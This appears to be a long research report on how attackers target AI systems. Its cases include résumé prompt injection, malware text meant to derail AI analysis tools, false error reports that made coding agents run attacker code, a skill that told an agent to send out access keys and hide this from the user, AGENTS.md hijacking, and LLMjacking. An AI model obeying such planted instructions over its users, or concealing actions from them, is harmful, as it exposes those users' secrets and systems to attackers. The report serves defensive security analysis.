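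*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from controlled experiments, not real hiring. The researchers added self-promoting text to résumés without claiming new qualifications. The text reliably raised an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similarly good and few of them used it. The advantage shrank as more applicants used it and collapsed once the practice was widespread. When candidates differed in quality, the text helped less on average but occasionally lifted a weaker applicant above a stronger one.

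A ranking has a limited number of top places, so applicants who use the same trick cancel out each other's gains. Theft isn't limited in this way, because an instruction that makes one company's mail assistant send out passwords works just as well after another company's passwords have been stolen, at least until defenders learn to recognise it.

Malware authors have also begun to include text meant for language models, because security analysts now often use these models for a first assessment of suspicious files. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by the security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, describes Mac malware that copies browser data and the computer's password store and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS links the malware with high confidence to activity aligned with North Korea.

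The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and exhausted memory, along with false security warnings. The text around them imitates the markers that an analysis tool might use to separate its own instructions from the file it is examining. SentinelLABS concludes that the aim is to make the model abandon, shorten or refuse the analysis. Earlier malware had tried simpler versions. SentinelLABS mentions a 2025 Windows proof of concept with a single instruction, and leaked code from the Shai-Hulud malware that included a string meant to stop Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from examining it.

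SentinelLABS examined only the file and reports no case in which the messages derailed an analysis. The title of Mascellino's (2026) trade-press article on the finding, *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage*, could lead readers to think the evasion succeeded. A month after someone uploaded the file to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, the static scanners there still did not detect it. That isn't evidence that the messages worked, because static scanners generally look for known patterns in a file and don't use a language model.

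Even a partial success could help the malware's operator, since a file that an AI tool fails to finish analyzing may wait a long time for a human analyst. But the trick could also backfire. A harmless program has little reason to contain error messages from the tool inspecting it, so a well-designed tool could treat them as suspicious.

### Attacks designed by researchers

In June 2026 Tenet Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, published an attack on coding agents that it calls "agentjacking". The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. The key for submitting reports is public so that any visitor's browser can send one, which also lets an outsider submit a false report. Developers connect Sentry to their coding agents and ask the agents to fix open errors. In Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026),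 the false report suggests a fix in the style of Sentry's own guidance, and the agent runs the attacker's code with the developer's permissions.

*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an 85% success rate across the most popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the rate came from controlled tests, and agents ran the attacker's code even when told to ignore untrusted data. Neither article gives the number of attempts. Coding agents get new models every few months, so the rate describes these products as of the first half of 2026.

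The rate is still about fifty times the 1.6% from the summarising trial, partly because of how the attack is designed. Nearly all the texts from the web contain instructions for a model to drop its task, which stand out on a web page. The false error report, by contrast, fits the task, since the developer has asked for repairs and the planted text looks like one.

Tenet also counts 2,388 organisations as exposed because they had a valid public key. The key lets an outsider send them a false report, but some may not have a coding agent that reads such reports. Accounts of the test also differ. Tenet Security writes that more than 100 agents acted on planted errors "in controlled testing", and that it confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports that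 AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code.

The difference matters because a hundred agents could belong to a few organisations. If SC Media's version is right, one reusable method made agents at more than a hundred independent companies follow an outsider's instructions. If a criminal had done this and caused losses, it would have been a mass compromise. Even on the narrower reading, the test is strong evidence that one method can work on several organisations' agents with little adjustment.

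Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. The Next Web reports that Sentry acknowledged it, called it "technically not defensible" and declined to fix the underlying design, but added a filter for one specific text. Coding agents have the same weakness with any outside material they consult, such as support tickets and documentation, so a change at Sentry alone would not have removed it.

In October 2026, Zenity Labs, the research arm of another company that sells agent security, demonstrated how an attacker could use one manipulated agent to reach others. It examined Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform on which businesses run their own AI agents. According to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), one message to a publicly reachable agent made it reveal its temporary cloud credentials. By default, those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent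 in the same customer account and region. The researchers could download the agents' code, read private conversations and change the agents' long-term memory. Those changes could keep the agents under an attacker's control.

Only the first step manipulated a model, and it was a direct prompt injection, since the attacker was chatting with the agent. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *AgentCorruption* that cloud teams have known the rest of the pattern for years. Most of the damage resulted from the broad permissions, which supports David C's advice to assume that an injected agent will misuse every tool it has. Amazon does not regard the finding as a vulnerability. Getting in had nevertheless become harder in February, and Cornelißen reports that Amazon reduced the default permissions sometime between June and the end of September, before Zenity published.

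All the agents within reach belonged to one customer, so a criminal would have had to find another suitable public agent to attack the next organisation. The finding shows that an attacker could gain deep access to one victim, but it doesn't give a success rate. An attacker who tried many public agents might have found that most of them refused or lacked the necessary tool.

Other demonstrations more closely resemble the planted web text. Zenity Labs' *Security Research*, a list of the team's work, includes a case in which the researchers took over ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, through one planted comment on X. They used it to send phishing messages to the victim's WhatsApp contacts and place an Amazon order on the victim's card. In another case, they extracted data from Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, through a web form for prospective customers, without the victim clicking anything.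 In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

These successes are good evidence that capable people can find a way into many agent products, but much weaker evidence about the typical product, because teams seldom publish failed attacks.

### Why adaptive attackers do better

A site owner who copies a famous phrase onto a page is using the same text for every AI system that visits. The owner usually never learns how any of them responded, so can't improve the text. The wording is also familiar to defenders, and developers can train models to resist it. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the texts they studied contain open attempts to override the model's task, and that 43% also contain language meant to disable its safeguards.

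An adaptive attacker opens an account on a product, or installs a copy, and tests different wordings in private. Each response shows whether the last change helped. Failures have few consequences because the intended victim never sees them, and the attacker needs to send only the version that worked.

Software can do much of this. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that measure how far a model's answer is from the one the attacker wants, then alter the planted text step by step to reduce the difference. Some of these attacks require full access to the model, others use only its answers, and researchers have built versions that need no contact with the target model. The resulting text often looks like gibberish to a reader. Zhang and colleagues found no such text in the hireEZ CVs, where all the instructions were readable and about 60% of them combined several well-known tricks.

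Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly, so a low success rate per attempt doesn't mean that few determined attackers will succeed. If each attempt had a 0.6% chance of success, like the closed models' rate in the summarising trial, 100 independent attempts would give a 45% chance of at least one success, and 300 would give 84%. Real attempts are not independent. A text that has failed against a model will probably fail again, so repeating it works less well than these figures suggest, but an attacker who learns from each response can do better than them.

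Researchers normally rehearse an attack in private and measure it after they have found a wording that works, so Tenet's 85% is best understood as the reliability of a finished attack. The 1.6% is an average over texts whose writers, as far as anyone knows, never tuned them to a particular model. The two figures are compatible, and neither is an estimate of how often criminals succeed.

How much an attacker can test an attack depends on the target. Someone who submits a scam advert soon learns whether it ran and can submit another version. A malware author can test a file against a downloaded model, although the analyst's tool may use a different one. Job applicants have fewer ways to test hidden instructions in their CVs. Zhang and colleagues assume that applicants can neither inspect nor query an employer's system, and a rejection letter rarely reveals how the software assessed a CV. This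 may help explain why these instructions remain so basic.

Khodayari and colleagues also link the modest effect of today's planted web texts to most of them being fixed strings, and they warn that the effect could grow. They expect site owners to get better at recognising which agent is visiting and to tailor instructions to it. Their prediction is plausible because the methods exist, but the texts they collected show little sign that many people are trying this yet.

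### What demonstrations leave out

Researchers choose a product they can break, and they often set the agent's permissions and act as its user. A criminal has to find victims who already meet the conditions the attack requires. The Sentry attack does nothing until a developer asks an agent to look at recent errors. The AgentCore attack needed an agent that was open to the public and had a tool for fetching web addresses. Tenet's count of exposed organisations covers only one such condition, the public key.

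A demonstration can also end as soon as the test code has run. A thief would still need to find something valuable, get it out and turn it into money without being traced, and could fail at any step. Tenet argues that security products miss its attack because the developer's agent is authorised to do everything it does. That would help a thief at first, but using stolen cloud keys from an unfamiliar place could still leave traces in the victim's logs.

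A success rate measured on one day also can't capture how defenders respond afterward. Some responses achieve little, such as Sentry's filter, which blocks a single text that a criminal could rewrite. Amazon's narrower default permissions should hold up better, because they limit what an attacker can reach with stolen credentials, whatever wording tricked the agent.

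## Malicious add-ons, software packages and coding agents

Attackers have reached far more users of AI software by tampering with something those users already trusted, such as an add-on, a software package or a project's settings file, than by planting instructions on web pages. A planted page has no effect until an agent visits it, and models usually ignore the instructions found on real pages. Most of the tampering attacks could have succeeded without misleading any model.

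### From publication to the victim's files

Programmers build most software partly from ready-made packages downloaded from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Anyone can publish there, and marketplaces for agents' add-ons work in much the same way. An attacker can publish a new package or add-on under an appealing name, but it starts with no users. Hijacking an established package is harder, because the attacker has to steal its maintainers' publishing key or slip a change into its code. If the hijack succeeds, the attacker can reach everyone who uses the package.

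Malicious versions are often installed without anyone choosing them, because packages depend on other packages and many companies' build systems automatically fetch the newest permitted version of each one. A hijacked release can therefore reach thousands of machines within an hour. A package can also contain a script that runs during installation, before anyone has used the software. Coding agents add to the risk because a developer may let them choose and install packages with little review.

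Once the code runs, it can do whatever the person who installed it can do. On a programmer's machine, that normally includes reading files that contain passwords and access keys. Some of those keys may let the attacker publish other packages, which can then steal more passwords and keys.

Coding agents also rely on files that older security tools seldom treat as dangerous. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) sorts these files by whether they execute commands, instruct the agent, connect it to services or extend the developer's software. Its example of a file that executes commands came in a folder labelled as a coding challenge. Opening the folder in an editor could trigger a download of hidden code. The file resembled those used in campaigns, often attributed to North Korea, that infect IT workers through fake technical tests.

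One example of an instruction file is a skill that directed the agent to send access keys to an outside address. The text described this as maintenance and advised the agent not to mention it to the user. No antivirus program had detected the file in the nearly two months it had been active. Two other files redirected Claude Code's traffic from Anthropic to other companies' servers, whose operators could then read the user's prompts and source code. Some users may have installed such a file on purpose to get cheaper access to the model, but the operator would still see their data.

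Of these examples, only the skill depended on a model following a malicious instruction. The coding-challenge file would have worked in an ordinary editor, and redirecting the traffic did not require deceiving the model.

Quintero works for VirusTotal, which Google owns, and the article promotes VirusTotal's AI-based file analysis. The claim that ordinary scanners miss such files is still plausible, because instructions written in ordinary language may contain no known malicious code.

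### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw became popular quickly in January 2026, and almost anyone could publish a skill on its marketplace, ClawHub. On 1 February, Koi Security reported that it had checked all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

Many of these skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or video summarisers. Their documentation listed a prerequisite to install first, which was actually malware. On Macs it was usually Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. An agent that read the documentation might install the malware itself, but the trick worked equally well on a person who followed the steps.

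Snyk, another security company, confirmed malicious content in only 76 of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace, or about 2%. The two companies used different criteria and looked at different times, and one large campaign can change the share a lot. All 76 skills contained malicious code and 91% also contained prompt injection, so attackers seem to have used prompt injection mostly to support ordinary malware.

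These numbers are all counts of listings. Neither company reported how many people installed a malicious skill and lost something, and ClawHub's download figures were of little help because the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had shown that anyone could inflate them. A campaign with hundreds of listings may have had thousands of victims or very few.

OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill published on ClawHub. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, an AI model examines what the package's code does and looks for unsafe instructions in its text. ClawHub then approves the skill, attaches a warning or blocks it. This should catch plain copies of known malware. It is less reliable when the purpose of an instruction depends on context. A backup skill, for example, is supposed to send files to an outside server. A scan at publication also can't examine anything the skill later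 downloads from another site.

Google Threat Intelligence Group calls this route opportunistic because the attacker can't choose who installs a skill. The group adds that malicious skills are easy to make and distribute, which may attract many kinds of attacker.

The best figures for the following months come from ESET, an antivirus company that examined 900,000 skills in public repositories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the number ESET considered suspicious grew from around 10,000 to over 25,000 during the first half of 2026. The number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000.

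If the 900,000 skills include all those flagged by the end of June, about one in 300 was malicious. That is far below the 12% Koi Security found in one marketplace during one campaign. The fivefold rise is hard to interpret without knowing how many skills existed in January. People published skills rapidly during those months, so the malicious share may have grown much less than the number of malicious skills, or even fallen.

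Another reason ESET's count of suspicious skills is a poor measure of attacks on users is that it includes both traps for the people who install them and tools that attackers or legitimate security testers would install knowingly. One toolset offered features for authorised attack testing but could also steal credentials and keep privileged access to a machine. Some toolsets delivered Mimikatz, a program for extracting Windows passwords. ESET's figures, like Koi Security's, describe what was available rather than how many people it harmed.

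### TeamPCP and LiteLLM

The makers of malicious skills had to attract each user, but TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, targeted software that many organisations already ran. Besides LiteLLM, its targets in March 2026 included Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws, and projects from the security company Checkmarx.

LiteLLM's maintainers ran Trivy as a safety check when they built new versions, and they believe the attackers got LiteLLM's publishing key through the compromised Trivy. On 24 March the attackers used the key to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI.

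Google Threat Intelligence Group calls the credential-stealing program in these attacks SANDCLOCK. It ran in build environments, the systems on which organisations assemble and test their software, and stole secrets such as GitHub tokens and keys for Amazon's cloud. TeamPCP made money from the stolen secrets by partnering with ransomware gangs and data-extortion groups. LiteLLM posed a further risk because it may hold keys for several companies' models. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned in May that many such keys could have been exposed, but did not say how many.

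The number of victims is uncertain. FutureSearch, the company whose programmer discovered the LiteLLM malware, counted about 47,000 downloads of the two versions in 46 minutes. Many downloads probably went to automated systems, and one company can download a package hundreds of times. But a single download to a build server can expose the keys to a whole company's cloud, so the download count could overstate or understate the harm.

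Mandiant handled many investigations connected with the campaign, and its technology chief, Charles Carmakal, said in late March that more than 1,000 business software environments were dealing with the effects of the Trivy compromise. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train AI models, confirmed a breach connected with LiteLLM and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Neither figure comes with a list of victims that outsiders could check, but together they make it very likely that the campaign was a mass compromise.

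The attack could have done more damage, but a mistake in one of the malicious versions made an infected computer start copies of the same process until it ran out of memory. The FutureSearch programmer investigated the crash and found the malware, and PyPI blocked the package soon afterwards.

None of this required the attackers to manipulate a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group says an intruder who gained access through a compromised AI package could use the victim's internal AI systems to find and collect confidential files, but it does not report that TeamPCP did this.

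### Coding tools in Google's September findings

Google Threat Intelligence Group published its next report on AI and hacking on 8 September 2026. According to Coker, the group warned that AI coding tools had become a primary target and that their rapid adoption had contributed to several large supply-chain compromises in 2025 and early 2026. It gave two reasons: developers now have many more open-source packages made specifically for AI, and they write software so quickly with AI assistants that they probably check other people's packages less carefully. Both are plausible, though the second is inferred rather than measured.

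The report's main example is again TeamPCP, which used a credential stealer called Dustmaker. The malware reads tokens from the memory of the temporary machines that GitHub uses to build and test projects. The group can use those tokens to publish a compromised package that passes automated trust checks. These checks typically confirm that a package came from the project's real build system, so a package that attackers publish from inside that system passes.

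Dustmaker also tampers with coding assistants by adding or changing files in the hidden folders where they keep project settings. Developers rarely look in these folders. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, some of these files set up commands to run automatically when a developer starts or builds a project, while others push the assistant to run the attackers' scripts. The group also put text in its code comments to make AI security scanners fail or skip the analysis, much as the Mac malware studied by SentinelLABS did.

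Dustmaker is already running on a machine when it changes an assistant's settings, so the attackers didn't need the assistant to get in. The subverted assistant may still help the malware stay hidden or start again after someone removes it. The altered files could matter more to a colleague who later downloads the same project and opens it with an agent, because whether the malware runs on the colleague's machine might depend on how the agent responds to the malicious settings.

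These methods come from malware that criminals used on real victims, so they are much better evidence of intent than a researcher's demonstration. But neither account gives the number of assistants that ran the attackers' scripts or of scanners that skipped a file. Dustmaker's conventional code could account for all the known thefts.

SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that TeamPCP has used more than half a dozen methods against AI tools and open-source development. It also attributes to the group a separate campaign in which AI agents collected credentials on a large scale within six hours. Coker and SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials in under* (2026) attribute that campaign only to an unnamed attacker with financial motives. Who ran the campaign matters little for the security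 of coding tools, because the attacker was the one using the AI.

TeamPCP has released some of its malware as open source, and Google expects other groups to copy its tactics. Coker reports that the group steals credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

### Amazon Q, Nx and Cline

In other compromises, attackers gave an AI tool instructions, and its response could affect the outcome. The Amazon Q attacker wanted the tool to do the damage, the Nx malware used AI tools to look for secrets, and in Cline's case the attacker probably got in through an AI agent.

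Amazon Q is a coding assistant available as an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The extension is open source, so anyone can propose changes to its code. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports the attacker's claim to have obtained administrator credentials through a proposal submitted on 13 July 2025. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, says the attacker used an access token to add malicious code, which then went automatically into a release. That release, version 1.84.0, came out on 17 July.

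The malicious code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line tool and give it a prompt. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the prompt was a request for commands that would wipe the user's machine and cloud resources. The plan therefore depended on the model complying with that request.

A syntax error stopped the code from running, so the model's response was never tested. AWS found no changes to any customer's systems, revoked the credentials and released version 1.85.0 without the malicious code. According to SC Media, people had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its release. Only those who received version 1.84.0 were exposed, and AWS does not say how many did.

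CyberInsider reports that the attacker claimed to be exposing "AI security theater". That may be true, in which case the attacker may not have tried very hard to make the code work. The prompt made the attack more newsworthy but probably less dangerous, because an attacker who can put code into an extension can usually delete files directly, without relying on a model that might refuse.

On 26 August 2025, someone used a stolen key to publish malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building large JavaScript projects. Nx had several million downloads a week at the time. A script in the malicious versions ran during installation and collected access tokens, other keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also checked whether the victim had the command-line version of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If so, it started that AI tool with its usual permission requests turned off and prompted it to search the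 computer for files that might contain secrets.

The malware then created a public repository with "s1ngularity" in its name on the victim's own GitHub account and posted the stolen data there. This exposed the victims' secrets to anyone who looked, but it also made victims unusually easy for researchers to count. The cloud security company Wiz identified about 1,700 users whose data leaked this way. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public, affecting at least 480 more accounts, most of which belonged to organisations. In all, Wiz counted 2,180 affected accounts and 7,200 affected repositories.

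Many victims had none of the AI tools installed, and GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, found that some of the tools refused to run the search. Those refusals did little to protect victims because the script's ordinary code took access tokens anyway. The damage stopped growing mainly because npm removed the malicious versions within hours and GitHub hid the public repositories the next day, although anyone could have copied the data before then.

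The Nx attack is a confirmed case of criminals using victims' AI tools against them at scale, but the theft did not depend on those tools. Many of the machines had no AI tool to manipulate, so the 2,180 accounts cannot all be counted as victims of AI manipulation.

The Cline project, which makes an open-source coding agent, used another agent, based on Claude, to sort users' problem reports on GitHub. The Cline case began on 9 February 2026, when the security researcher Adnan Khan published a warning showing that an instruction in a report's title could make this sorting agent run an outsider's code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file such a report.

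The sorting agent had no direct access to Cline's publishing keys, but it shared a store of temporary files with the automated job that published new releases and had access to the keys. An attacker could plant a malicious file in that store and wait for the release job to use it. Cline removed the vulnerable sorting agent after Khan's article appeared, but when it replaced its keys it missed one that was still valid.

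On 17 February someone used a stolen key to publish a version of Cline's command-line package on npm. It contained the normal Cline software plus an instruction to install OpenClaw on the user's computer. The version stayed up for about eight hours, and StepSecurity, a company that protects software build systems, estimated that it was downloaded 4,000 times.

The package installed OpenClaw, which is legitimate software, but did not start it. Researchers have reported no resulting theft from users. The damage was small more because of the attacker's choice than because of any defence, since the attacker could have used the same key to publish a credential stealer like the one in Nx. Cline's widely used extension for code editors was not affected.

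The sequence of events suggests that the attacker very likely got the key by subverting the sorting agent. If so, one prompt injection led to unwanted software on thousands of machines, without requiring any affected user's own agent to follow a malicious instruction. An attacker who wants to reach many users may do better to target one agent in a popular project's release process than to target the agents of all its users.

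### The instruction file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, described an attack that uses a file called AGENTS.md. Owners of software projects use such files to give coding agents standing instructions, for example on how to test a change. OpenAI's Codex and several other agents read the file from the folder where they start work. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that Claude Code has also read it since September if the folder doesn't contain Claude Code's own type of instruction file.

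Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that the company's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a package already known to be malicious. The agent had started its session in the customer's Downloads folder and was following an AGENTS.md file there. VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) describes the file as 13 KB of what looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the installation presented near the end as preparation for the user's task. The malicious file was real, but the delivery method that Forever Security described was a demonstration.

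The agent accepted the malicious instruction and began to act on it, so the prompt injection worked. The attack as a whole failed because Forever Security's software blocked the installation before any malicious code ran. This is good evidence of an attempt on a real user, and it includes a record of the agent's response, which the texts collected from web pages lack.

Forever Security then built a web page that saved a file into a visitor's Downloads folder without asking for permission. On an isolated test machine, the company started Codex in that folder with the original malicious file, and Codex fetched and ran the real package. An attacker could therefore deliver such a file through a web page, but neither the company nor its customer could find out how the original file had arrived. The customer might have downloaded it with other material, or another program might have put it there.

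*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports the discovery separately from the tests. Forever Security's executive summary conflates the two. It describes a website dropping a file onto an employee's computer, then states that the company caught this on a real customer's machine. KIberblick is more cautious, noting that nobody knows where the file came from and that the company's article is also advertising.

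In Forever Security's tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack, 2026) reports a rate of about half for Claude Code. The instruction looked like part of the agent's task, as in Tenet's test with false error reports.

About half of Forever Security's customers had started a coding agent in a Downloads folder, with more than 1,300 sessions in Claude Code alone. These customers probably use agents more than most companies do, and a customer may be counted because of a single employee. Still, the figures show that the necessary conditions are fairly common. It's unclear from them how many of those folders contained a malicious file, and Forever Security reports finding one on only one customer's machine.

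An agent could ignore instruction files in folders that browsers write to, or ask the user before following them. Either change would remove much of the danger with little disruption to ordinary projects, which people rarely keep among their downloads. Forever Security therefore overstates its case when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as intended.

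### Reach, harm and the role of the AI

The AGENTS.md file could do harm only if an agent followed it, and its only known target was one machine. The attacks with many confirmed victims, on Nx and through TeamPCP's packages, could steal secrets with ordinary code. The Cline attack combined the two patterns. It probably began with one subverted agent, and it then spread through conventional software distribution.

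| Case | People or systems reached | Confirmed harm | Was subverting the AI necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw skills, early 2026 | 341 malicious listings in Koi Security's count; number of installations unknown | Skills delivered password-stealing malware; no reliable count of victims | Usually not, because users could install the malware themselves |
| TeamPCP and LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 47,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions; more than 1,000 business environments affected through Trivy | Theft of cloud keys and other secrets, some of it leading to extortion; exact number of victims unknown | No |
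| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Unknown for the malicious version; the extension had over 964,000 installations in total | None, because the code failed to run | The plan relied on it, but ordinary code could have done the same damage |
| Nx, August 2025 | Several million downloads in a normal week; number for the malicious versions unclear | Leaked data or exposed repositories at 2,180 GitHub accounts | No, although the malware used AI tools where it found them |
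| Cline, February 2026 | About 4,000 downloads | Unwanted installation of OpenClaw; no reported theft | Very probably, but only to steal the publishing key |
| AGENTS.md, October 2026 | One known machine | None, because monitoring software blocked the installation | Yes |

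## Theft of AI accounts, computing power and model outputs

TeamPCP's trade in stolen credentials for AI tools is part of a larger market. Thieves can sell access to powerful models without touching the victim's files, because the models are expensive to use and some people can't buy access openly. Other intruders run models on a victim's cloud account, and some AI companies send a competitor's model millions of questions and train their own models on the answers. All of this happens on a much larger scale than any known hijacking of agents, and most of it doesn't require misleading a model.

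### How thieves get into AI accounts

A program that uses a commercial model identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters the provider uses to identify which account to bill. A person who uses the model in a browser logs in once, and the browser keeps a session token as proof. Anyone who copies the key or the token can use the account. A copied token also gets around multi-factor authentication, because the real user has already completed that step.

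Thieves often collect both with infostealers, malicious programs that may be hidden in a copy of a popular game. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a collection of infostealer data that appeared on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026. Kirk works for Okta, a company that sells login security. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and included thousands of valid session tokens for big technology and AI companies, but only dozens of valid API keys in plain text. The token count is only a rough measure of AI account theft because Google, Microsoft and Amazon each use one login for many services, so a stolen Google token may belong to someone who has never used Gemini.

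Some infostealers now also take the configuration files of coding assistants, according to Mitchell's account of Google's September findings. These files can contain API keys in plain text and settings that determine which model receives the developer's requests. An assistant's resistance to prompt injection doesn't prevent this theft, because ordinary malware can copy the files. Coker reports that Google also found a server that criminals used to sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Only some of these were keys for AI services.

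Average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to Mitchell. Demand rose sharply for accounts with Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. The prices are good evidence that thieves can find buyers, but they don't measure how many accounts thieves steal, because prices would also rise if providers closed stolen accounts faster.

### The resale market

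Buyers often get a key to the reseller's own service instead of a stolen account. The service passes their prompts to the real model through one of many accounts and returns the answers. Kirk found discounts of 70% to 90% on normal subscription prices. According to Okta, one reseller, Poison Claude, charges 5% to 15% of the official price per token. It gets its supply by opening Amazon cloud accounts that come with a $100 bonus credit. A configuration mistake by its operators revealed nearly 900 active users.

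In that case the company that gave away the credit bears the loss, rather than a customer whose key was stolen. This fraud can be highly automated. Kirk describes an AI video company with a free trial that received more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts in a month, from only 251 network addresses. Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported automated registration and trial abuse in May. Other sellers rent out existing accounts. eSentire, a security company, found an advert for ChatGPT Plus from $6.99 a month, under which the renter would share the account with its original owner.

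The gray market attracts buyers with access as well as low prices. US companies don't officially offer their leading models in mainland China, where developers can reportedly buy Claude tokens for as little as 10% of the usual price, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. Some middlemen use stolen credit cards, but others only break the providers' terms of service, so the size of this market is a poor measure of theft.

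### Running models at a victim's expense

Sysdig, a cloud security company, calls the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through stolen credentials or exposed servers "LLMjacking". It compares this to illicit cryptomining, in which intruders use other people's computers to earn cryptocurrency. In the first documented cases, in mid-2024, thieves stole cloud credentials and checked which models the account could already use. By September they were also trying to switch on models the owner had not enabled, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*. Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose more than $100,000 a day.

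Investigators have since seen losses of that size. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant, draws on responses to real break-ins. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. They included banks, retailers and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region.

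The largest bills reached about $1 million, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Antipov's *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов. Хакеры продавали безлимитный ИИ по $60* (2026), a Russian report on the same findings, describes criminals who sold unlimited access for $60 while a victim received a bill for almost $1 million. Kirk had already mentioned a bill of nearly $1 million in September, and another of $25,000 that a software architect received in April. The two bills of almost $1 million may belong to the same victim. Incident responders tend to see the worst cases, so the typical loss could be much smaller.

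A break-in in April 2026 shows how such bills arise. An attacker found an exposed GitHub access token and used it to enter an organisation's cloud. According to Mitchell, the attacker then enabled the cloud's AI services, installed software for accessing models, started new machines and asked for a higher limit on graphics hardware. An administrator setting up a genuine AI project might do the same things, which makes the intrusion hard to recognise. Kirk recommends spending caps and keys that work only from approved network addresses. A cap is especially useful because it limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft.

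Some attackers steal computing power for reasons other than money. Google suspects that UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, ran open-weight models inside cloud environments it had broken into. Gizmodo presents the group's role as established, but SiliconANGLE and *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) describe it as suspected. The group has targeted academic, medical and military research institutions in North America since 2023 and stayed undetected in some networks for more than a year. These institutions already use a lot of computing power, so an extra model may not stand out.

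Running the model inside the victim's cloud also keeps the prompts away from commercial AI companies, which could otherwise detect the misuse and close the account. Only the victim, or someone investigating the victim's cloud, is likely to see the activity. This leaves a gap in the public evidence, because those companies are among the main sources of information about how attackers use AI.

A stolen key can hide an attacker in another way. Anthropic describes extortionists who used a victim's AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which they broke into. The provider's billing records would at first have pointed to the key's owner.

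### What decoy servers recorded

Some organisations run their own AI servers and leave them open to the internet by mistake. The security company Pillar Security set up honeypots, or decoy servers, to study who looks for them. The attackers it studied targeted servers that answer prompts and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. Techzine reports that the decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day, which implies about 36 days of recording.

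Pillar linked the traffic to a campaign it named Operation Bizarre Bazaar, in which cooperating criminals found exposed servers, checked that they worked and made money from the access. This link is good evidence of an organised business. A count of scans alone would be less informative, because many people scan the internet out of curiosity or for research.

The number of sessions is a much weaker guide to the number of victims. One scanner can open thousands of sessions, and a study with twice as many decoys might have recorded twice as many. Researchers also can't learn from decoys how many real servers the criminals found and resold. For the owner, an exposed MCP server could be worse than an exposed model, because an attacker might be able to use the connected tools directly, for example to read files, without having to get a model to do it.

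### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, developers send questions to a strong "teacher" model and train a weaker "student" model to produce similar answers. With enough examples, the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities, even if its developers have no access to the teacher's parameters. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission.

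In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The prompts were meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, in the language of the question, instead of the summary it usually shows users. Google inferred from the range of questions that someone wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and "lowered the risk", which leaves open how much the campaign had obtained by then.

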